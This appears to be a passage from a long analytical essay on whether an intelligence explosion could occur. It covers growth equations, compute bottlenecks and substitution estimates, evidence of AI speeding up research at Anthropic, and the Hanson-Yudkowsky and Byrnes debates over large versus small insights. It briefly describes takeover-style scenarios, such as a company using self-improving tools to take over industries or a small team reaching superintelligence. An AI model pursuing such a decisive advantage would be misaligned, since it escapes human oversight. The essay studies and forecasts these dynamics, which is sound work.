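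Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Feedback loops vary widely in speed. Replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training of a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fast loops are a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that kept rewriting the software around it would make some gains and then run out, unless something else improved. The slow loops could get much faster, but each probably has some minimum time.

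Ord therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time nears its minimum, growth settles into a much faster exponential, assuming that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. (If each round adds a fixed amount instead, growth becomes linear.) Finally, ability approaches a ceiling. On this account, the acceleration is temporary even if no barrier appears. The account also makes a company's generation times worth tracking, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report them.

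### Fast growth without a singularity

Whether growth is singular says little about how fast it is over any period that matters. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved several growth equations that lie close to the borderline. Two of them make the point well:

- If f(A) = A^1.01, growth is singular. Starting from 1, A passes every finite level before time 100.
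- If f(A) = A(1 + log A), using natural logarithms, growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. It has no singularity.

At time 5, the path with a singularity has reached 169. The path without one has reached about 10⁶⁴, and it stays ahead until the last instant before time 100. If these were forecasts about AI, we would have far more reason to worry about the second path.

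According to Ord, the second equation is also a realistic possibility. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from, the total could grow at a rate proportional to A log A. In a smooth model, this case falls in a very narrow zone between exponential growth and growth that reaches a singularity. If improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, increasing returns normally produce accelerating growth without a singularity.

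Accelerating growth does not always point to a singularity either. Suppose ability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability grows about 310-fold in the first year but stays finite at every date. A forecaster who assumed a power law would wrongly infer from the first three months that a singularity lies ahead.

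Solomonoff did not expect the infinity in his equations to happen. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have broken down, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely within the 11 years. To illustrate what a research community a hundred times larger might do, he asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers and large computers, all arriving in a single year. People had originally had years to get used to each one.

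A singularity can also be harmless if it comes only from the choice of measure. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Reducing failures from one in a hundred tasks to one in a thousand makes this time ten times longer. At 100% reliability it becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. The time horizon published by the research organisation METR behaves in a similar way. It measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but the system could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

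## Computing power, data and chips as limits on the next step

Researchers may know what to try next but lack the means to try it. An improvement is within reach only if someone can build it and confirm that it works, and in AI research that takes chips and data as well as ideas.

Suppose a developer's AI systems propose a design that should beat the current one, but only in a training run ten times larger than the company's computing power allows. If that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the company can run the test in two and a half years. A design that needs a training run a thousand times too large would have to wait seven and a half years. If the company's computing power stays fixed, it can't run either test.

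Testing an improvement in small training runs cannot always replace testing it in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One is mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only part of the network. In his hypothetical example, it is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard design in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Other improvements do harm in small runs, so a developer that tested only small models would reject them.

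A bottleneck is an input that limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. Researchers disagree about whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck, or whether enough AI researchers could find ways to make progress without more of it.

### What unlimited labour can achieve on fixed chips

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function:

Y = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

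Here Y is research output, L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments. All three start at 1. The number ρ sets how easily labour can replace computing power. (At ρ = 0 the formula needs a limit, which is the square root of L times K.)

If K stays at 1 while L grows and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ) without passing it. This ceiling is 2 if ρ is −1 and 32 if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or above, Y has no ceiling.

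| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | None |

The last three rows are hard to tell apart at ten times the labour, so measurements from an early stage of automation would be little help in determining whether there is a ceiling.

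If Y has a ceiling, improvements keep coming, but they eventually take longer and longer. In the growth equation, research effort stops rising once Y is close to its ceiling, while ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate β. From then on, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the last.

Progress can still speed up for a while before it slows. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.25, so that r is 4, the top of Eth and Davidson's range before they adjusted it for fixed hardware. If ρ is −0.2, the growth rate peaks at nearly twice its starting value when software efficiency has grown 243-fold, and then falls. By the time efficiency has grown a millionfold, growth is slower than it was when AI took over the research.

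The absence of a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. At ρ = 0, doubling labour alone multiplies output by only 1.41. If r measures the return on labour and computing power together, it therefore has to be above 2, rather than above 1, for an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues count both in their estimate of about 1, so with computing power fixed the return would fall to about a half.

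The ceiling also depends on the weights given to labour and computing power. Setting both to 0.5 means assuming that 1% more of either would help equally today. With ρ at −0.2, raising labour's weight to 0.8 would raise the ceiling from 32 to 3,125, while lowering it to 0.2 would reduce the ceiling to about 3. Companies' computing power has grown much faster than their research staff, so labour may well be the scarcer input now, which would favour a high ceiling, but nobody has measured the weights.

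### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's reply

In a 2025 post, Epoch AI argued that any acceleration driven by software alone could last only until computing power ran short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where economists' estimates of how easily labour and machinery replace each other correspond to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion would end before software efficiency had improved tenfold.

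Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He takes the manufacturing figure to imply a ceiling of about six times the present pace. He notes that economists' estimates for various industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100 times the present pace. He doubts that any of them apply to AI research.

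He argues partly that the estimates come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The estimates also count workers without considering how clever or fast they are. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that AI progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That speed-up alone would exceed the ceiling for a ρ of −0.4. The guess comes from only eight people, but it would have to be badly wrong for the manufacturing figure to hold.

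Davidson also argues that companies would reorganise their research around abundant labour. They could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early, and make every part of their software more efficient. They could also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible, but he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

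He also replies that research needs experiments rather than computing power as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress would then increase both inputs, including the one assumed to be fixed.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software does not allow more of them, because developers use the savings to train better models. Davidson responds that, if this were right, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the previous ten years, but it did not. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over that period, so there was enough computing power for fewer experiments of that size.

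The figures support him for the world as a whole. Our World in Data reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, much faster than the recent growth in the supply of chips. But each developer is limited by its own supply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is increasing its spending on computing power fourfold a year, and OpenAI threefold. Each dollar also buys more computing power than it did the year before. The leading companies' supply may therefore have grown as fast as their training runs. If so, their history is weak evidence of what happens when large experiments become scarce.

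Davidson seems to think the best reply is that companies have several routes to better AI and need only one of them to work without large experiments. For example, they might learn enough from small experiments, or improve the programs around a model. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements will raise effective computing power 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

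### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure directly how easily computing power can replace labour. They collected 27 company-years of figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If the replacement is easy, a company should buy a lot more computing power per employee when salaries rise relative to the price of renting chips.

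The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response. If salaries rise by 1% relative to chip prices and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per employee, σ is 2. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways:

- With raw computing power as the input, σ is 2.58. Labour and computing power replace each other easily, and there is no ceiling.
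- With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing at all unless the number of experiments grows too.

The results differ because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to salaries. Computing power became far cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing power for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that one experiment at that scale became more expensive. Companies kept paying for such experiments, as they would if researchers could not do without them.

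Whitfill and Wu put the sceptic's answer to Davidson in mathematical form. They define the number of near-frontier experiments as research computing power divided by the computing power of full training runs, times a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. If a company can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand times as many. Better algorithms do not change the ratio, since they reduce the computing power needed for research runs and full training runs in the same proportion.

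Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' spending on computing power for research, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on this as on computing power for training in 2024, and applied that fraction to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on that number could be badly wrong.

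The figure of 2.58 also depends on how they handle the data. It falls to 1.49 if they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line. With equal weights it would mean a ceiling of roughly 325 times the starting pace. (It is only about one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out the absence of a ceiling.)

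Whitfill and Wu also find that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Later evidence

Later writers have mostly assumed a value for ρ instead of estimating one. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49% of the time, but he counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. He leaves shortages of computing power for experiments and training to future work, so the 49% does not include the risk that either shortage would prevent an explosion.

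Evidence from inside an AI company became available in November 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up in labour that this implies. The capabilities of Anthropic's models had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Larger training runs account for part of that progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2.5-fold or 3-fold. If labour and computing power matter equally and ρ is 0, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for some uncertainty, she estimates that labour has sped up four to nine times.

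The same calculation can test other values of ρ. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast on fixed chips, labour would have to grow 6.3-fold if ρ is 0, 7.7-fold if it is −0.2 and 10.8-fold if it is −0.4. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour would be enough. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits all of these values except −1.

But Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them. In one of his models, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times the labour alone gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but AI's share falls below half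 once Tadepalli counts the growth in research computing power.

If he is right, the feedback loop has relied on a steady supply of new chips from outside it, so Anthropic's recent record is a poor guide to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. This does not show that progress would stop without new chips.

### Better algorithms still need experiments

Cunningham and colleagues report that better software cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a basic measure of text prediction 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations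 to train. By comparison, Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest estimate for any model.

These figures understate how much computing power AI research needs, because the cost of training a model does not include the cost of the experiments that led to its design. A company can need only a modest final run because it has already paid for thousands of others. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

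Larsen and Dean (2026) rely on this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes slowing AI progress by having companies move computing power from improving their models to serving customers and studying safety. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in capabilities research. If that share fell to 15% and labour stayed the same, the production function implies that research would slow to 48% of its old pace at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, and to 38% at ρ = −1.

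Davidson gives an example of how improvements like mixture of experts could inflate estimates of r. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient. But in an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips, the company would still be training at its 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, where the new algorithms might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

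Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. With his illustrative numbers, a year between measurements would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91, and progress would fizzle out instead of becoming an intelligence explosion. He asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question.

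Epoch AI's suggestion that most software progress comes from better data has some experimental support. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, nearly a hundred million times fewer than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so the proportions may be different for frontier models.

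The data improved partly because people gathered more of the web and partly because they got better at extracting and filtering useful text. AI researchers could take over the filtering and do more of it. But they cannot gather text that nobody has written, or get the real-world feedback Reed discusses from inside a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks, but also cite an argument that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

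### The three loops and their delays

Fixed chips are an assumption about a short period. Over a longer one, AI could also help to supply the chips. The three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, run at very different speeds:

| Loop | What AI improves | What causes the delay | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and the programs around a model | Experiments and training runs | Seconds to months |
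| Chip technology | The computing power of each chip | Designing a chip, testing it and starting to manufacture it | Months to years |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories and the machines that go in them | Years |

If a lack of computing power stalls the software loop, the slower loops can end the stall. In the production function, doubling K doubles the ceiling on Y, so a developer with a ceiling of 32 would have a ceiling of 64 after its chips doubled. The ceiling would keep rising for as long as the supply of chips grew.

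The supply of AI computing power is growing fast. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

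Growth in computing power can end a stall in software progress without restarting an explosion. Suppose AI labour is so abundant that research output follows K, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 as before. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency settles into rapid but steady growth of about threefold a year. That growth accelerates only if the growth of computing power accelerates, which requires AI to speed up the chip loops themselves.

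New chips also do not help every part of research equally. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which measures of raw computing power leave out. The supply of AI labour can therefore grow faster than computing power for experiments. If ρ is negative, the slower-growing input increasingly limits research.

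A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's for a while if the company buys a larger share of new chips. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's computing power would have all of it in about five years if its supply grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold. Companies also need chips to serve their customers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Meeting that demand leaves fewer chips for research in the short run, though the revenue pays for more chips later.

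Whether progress in one loop can make up for a slowdown in another depends on the cause of the slowdown. More factories would end a chip shortage, and better chip designs would help if electricity ran short, since each chip could do more with the same power. Better software could keep progress going while a factory was being built. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of electricity, capital or economic growth could hold back computing power in general, and a lack of capital would slow both chip design and factory building. If AI systems could not learn some skill because nobody had the right data, none of the three loops would supply that data by itself.

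## Whether progress comes in a few large steps or many small ones

More chips won't help a developer that is missing an idea. How much one missing idea matters depends on whether AI progress consists of many small improvements or a few large ones.

Two hypothetical fields of research each have room for 20 doublings of ability. In one, 2,000 small ideas could each add a hundredth of a doubling. In the other, four large ideas could each add five doublings. Each idea has a 50% chance of working, independent of the others.

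| | 2,000 small ideas | Four large ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each success | 0.7% | 32-fold |
| Average total gain | 10 doublings | 10 doublings |
| Chance of no gain at all | Practically zero | 6% |
| Chance of less than a hundredfold gain | Practically zero | 31% |
| Chance of a millionfold gain | Practically zero | 6% |

The two fields do equally well on average, but the field with four large ideas is much more likely either to stall or to leap ahead. With small ideas, the total gain is 95% likely to fall between about 750-fold and 1,400-fold.

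In this calculation, researchers can skip an idea that fails. If each small idea depended on the success of the one before it, the first failure would end progress, usually within a few steps. Small ideas can also fail together, for example if they all refine a training method that has reached its limit. So small steps protect against a stall only when researchers have many independent ones to choose from.

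### The 2008 debate

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the size of the steps in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson imagines a company that secretly uses its own tools to improve those tools until it can take over most industries. He accepts that tools can improve one another quickly, but says these bursts of improvement usually end soon, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

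Hanson's real example, in "Friendly Teams", is the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

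Engelbart's case shows that small steps can also be out of reach. A team that can make a hundred small, easy improvements may get nowhere if it needs thousands. So if Hanson is right, a stall is unlikely for the world as a whole but quite likely for a small group working alone.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. In a comment on another of Hanson's posts, he attributed much of the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its work. He later titled an essay "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Better tools helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI system could improve the thing that does the designing.

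Yudkowsky argues for large steps in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. He defines an insight as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. One advance can also bring others within reach. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts and so to writing. But Yudkowsky concedes that insights don't repeat, since nobody can use Newton's route to calculus again to get a calculus twice as powerful. Each large step needs a new insight, so a series of them could stop at any point.

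In another essay from the debate, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when applied to itself, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. The growth equation gives the same result in the long run, because growth is steadily exponential only when r is exactly 1. Over a limited range, the difference between flatlining and FOOM is much smaller, since even progress that eventually fizzles can first bring a thousandfold gain.

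### The 2011 sequel

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street whether the first to benefit from an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the answer depends on how large, or "chunky", the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking are. If they are large, one team might find one, build a system that finds the next, and soon outdo everyone else combined.

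Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect large insights. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that a common factor underlies intelligence. Human reasoning has many specific failings, so a better design should be possible. The invention of science brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that brain chemistry could explain the common factor, that minds must give up some accuracy to work faster and use fewer resources, and that science required enough people to be in contact with one another, but no change in their brains.

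Hanson argued mainly from studies of innovation, in which most value comes from many small innovations. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence has about as wide a scope as anything could. He also noted that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Even Doug Lenat, who wrote the AI program whose design Yudkowsky most admired, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge rather than poor architecture.

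Hanson still expects superintelligence to exist and to owe its abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing power. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson has also predicted that AI will shorten the doubling time of the world economy to between a month and a year. But Hanson denies that one team could suddenly leave everyone else behind. In one respect, his view is more favourable to an intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky's, because the world would nearly always have some improvement within reach, whereas Yudkowsky's view requires each large insight to bring the next one within reach.

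Large steps could also come from how developers divide the work. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services from separate firms, including services that develop and upgrade other services. AI would then improve AI without any one system improving itself. Critics replied that one unified system would be more efficient, since many complex tasks do not split neatly into parts. Hanson compares their view to Marx's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms.

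### What the growth of human brains shows

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that better minds bring large returns is the evolution of human intelligence. In a short version of the argument, which he calls "incredibly oversimplified", he notes that *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. Each change took very roughly two million years. If every gain in intelligence had required exponentially more work from natural selection, the later change should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky concludes that returns did not diminish steeply over that range, and he reaches roughly the same conclusion in a more detailed analysis.

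Natural selection can cross only small gaps. Each mutation has to help as soon as it appears, as with the antibiotic-resistant enzyme. Selection also can't rely on several mutations arriving together, because the chance that a newborn carries two particular new mutations is around 1 in 10¹⁶, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The route from apes to humans must therefore have consisted mostly of changes that were useful one at a time. This supports Chalmers's argument that designers, who can plan, should be able to find a route too.

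This is the closest we have to evidence for Ord's positivity condition, which requires some improvement to be possible at every level. It covers the levels between an ape's mind and ours, and an intelligence explosion starts roughly where those levels end. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described weakens the evidence even for those levels, because if the improvements had stopped before producing us, nobody would be here to notice.

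Yudkowsky argues that AI should do better than our ancestors. Farming, science and computers never let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI system could use its gains to make all three kinds of change to itself.

The argument also requires the pressure of natural selection to have been roughly constant throughout. Yudkowsky says in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that selection didn't speed up. But in the history he guesses at there, language led to politics, which made it more valuable to outwit other people and so increased the selection pressure. If the pressure had tripled between one change and the next, and both changes took the same time, the second would have been three times as difficult.

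Hanson's main objection is that culture, rather than the design of our brains, explains most of the human advantage. Chimpanzees have some culture, but humans had language to pass ideas on precisely, free hands to use them, and more kinds of places to apply them. He thinks culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, and large ones after that. A small change in the brain could then have had an enormous effect by letting knowledge accumulate, and we could learn little from our species' success about the returns on further changes. AI systems would start well above this threshold, since they learn from human writing and developers can copy whatever one system has learned. They would benefit greatly from shared knowledge, but would not get the jump that humans got from crossing the threshold.

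The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a later debate, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at it could go unused for millions of years. The post compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales jump overnight when it finally does. AI companies constantly look for useful changes, so they should leave fewer easy gains unused.

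Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the same kind of brain was general enough to build nuclear plants. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality directly. Christiano's objection makes a sudden leap in AI less likely, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stall. If anything, it suggests that the changes separating us from chimpanzees were easy to make once natural selection favored them.

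The post also reports that neuron counts roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans. Only the second quadrupling led to mathematics and spaceships. Steps that look equal in the brain can have very unequal effects, so the size of an effect is a poor guide to the size of the step that produced it.

### One large gap and then a short climb

The most extreme version of the large-step view needs only one step. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and LLMs lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million similar repeating units and which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and the same brain later invented farming, science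 and rockets without any redesign.

Byrnes guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away, and he expects very rapid progress after it. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it will take only 0–30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. He says the forecast *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He thinks recursive self-improvement hardly matters, because a system good enough to do excellent AI research will already have got past the difficult part. If he is right, the discovery is a very large step, and the improvements after it are small and easy to reach.

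Byrnes argues that such a core could have gone undiscovered so far because even a simple answer can take a long time to find. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects LLMs to contribute to the discovery only as ordinary research tools do. But the AI system that refuted the exponential time hypothesis contributed much more than that. A new theory of intelligence would be harder to check than a proof, though, so it may be harder for AI to discover.

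Byrnes challenges anyone who expects gradual improvement to name an obstacle that would slow progress after the new AI becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could be one. Early versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. He also points out that LLMs have a simple core too, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took years of research to reach their present level.

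They also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games. Byrnes says getting it to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes very little more. Greenblatt estimates the second part takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That computation could delay a company with a large data centre only briefly, but delay the small team Byrnes imagines for much longer.

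Another commenter uses the evolutionary argument against Byrnes. If natural selection keeps only changes that help, the brain's algorithm probably combines many innovations, perhaps 20, each useful. Researchers who had found a few would have a weaker AI and might need a lot of work to find the rest. The commenter admits that one innovation might still provide most of the benefit.

A reply to this comment compares the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern engine through a series of cruder ones that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Even if evolution reached the human brain by small steps, researchers who copy it could therefore need one large step.

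Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with little computing power will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group builds powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research. He thinks jumps of that size are somewhat underrated.

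### If each insight is harder than the last

Yudkowsky also describes the case against his own view, in which most problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. An AI system that puts work w into improving itself then gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that gain to the work and trying again raises the gain to just 6.915. The system can always make another improvement, but the improvements soon become too small to matter.

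Rising difficulty doesn't always slow progress, because a better system can also do more work. Suppose each insight takes twice as much work as the last but makes research three times as fast. If the first takes a year, the second takes eight months and the fifth about ten weeks. But one exceptionally hard insight could still stall progress. If the fifth instead required a thousand times as much work, it would take nearly 200 years. Researchers with hundreds of small improvements to choose from would skip it.

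The falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is only partly relevant because it is an average over many improvements. It shows the trend but not how far a single insight might depart from it. An insight can also reset the trend by making a new set of easy improvements available, as calculus did for physics.

### What evidence would favour each side

The history of technology suggests that progress usually comes in small steps. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, single advances equal to more than about ten years of previous progress seem to be rare. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do what people can.) AI Impacts finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

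In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson similarly argues that no academic field progresses in large steps, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. If AI were different, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. This test is becoming less useful because AI companies keep many of their methods secret.

Graphs of AI ability are not much help in telling large steps from small ones, because progress can feel sudden even when its rate never changes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Researchers report its rise from 5 to 15 as a modest gain on some benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

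A better test would be to remove techniques from a modern system one at a time and measure how much worse it gets. It would support Hanson if hundreds of techniques each contributed a little, and Yudkowsky if one or two accounted for nearly all of the decline. The gap between competitors is also evidence, because a company with a large secret insight should pull years ahead. The strongest support for Byrnes's view would be a small group matching the leading models with a thousandth of their computing power.

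LLMs provide evidence for both sides. Much of their ability comes from enormous amounts of text and computation, as Hanson expected of advanced AI. One of Byrnes's commenters notes that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that architecture matters less than scale. Patel and Han found that better data had improved training more than better recipes had. Greenblatt counts the huge investment in AI as evidence of about two to one for a gradual rise over a sudden one.

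On the other hand, one fairly simple method now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of general insights than to a large collection of specialised tools. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of changes, such as the transformer, account for much of the measured progress, which also supports Yudkowsky's picture. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too long.

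AI progress so far looks like a few large steps, each followed by many small ones. As long as small improvements to LLMs remain plentiful, a complete stall is unlikely. But their number is weak evidence about whether superintelligence requires another large step, or how hard that step would be.

In 2025 Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come mainly from LLMs that scale up to the full automation of AI research. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that scaling LLMs leads all the way to superintelligence, and said he was even less sure of that figure. If these estimates are roughly right, AI systems could well take over AI research while superintelligence still requires at least one large new idea, which they would then have to find themselves.

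## What AI systems working on AI have achieved

AI systems now write training code, speed up training runs and choose experiments for the companies that build them. Each success shows that one improvement was within reach. For an intelligence explosion to continue, an improvement must also leave the next system better able to make another, and researchers have tested for this far less often.

### Recursive gain

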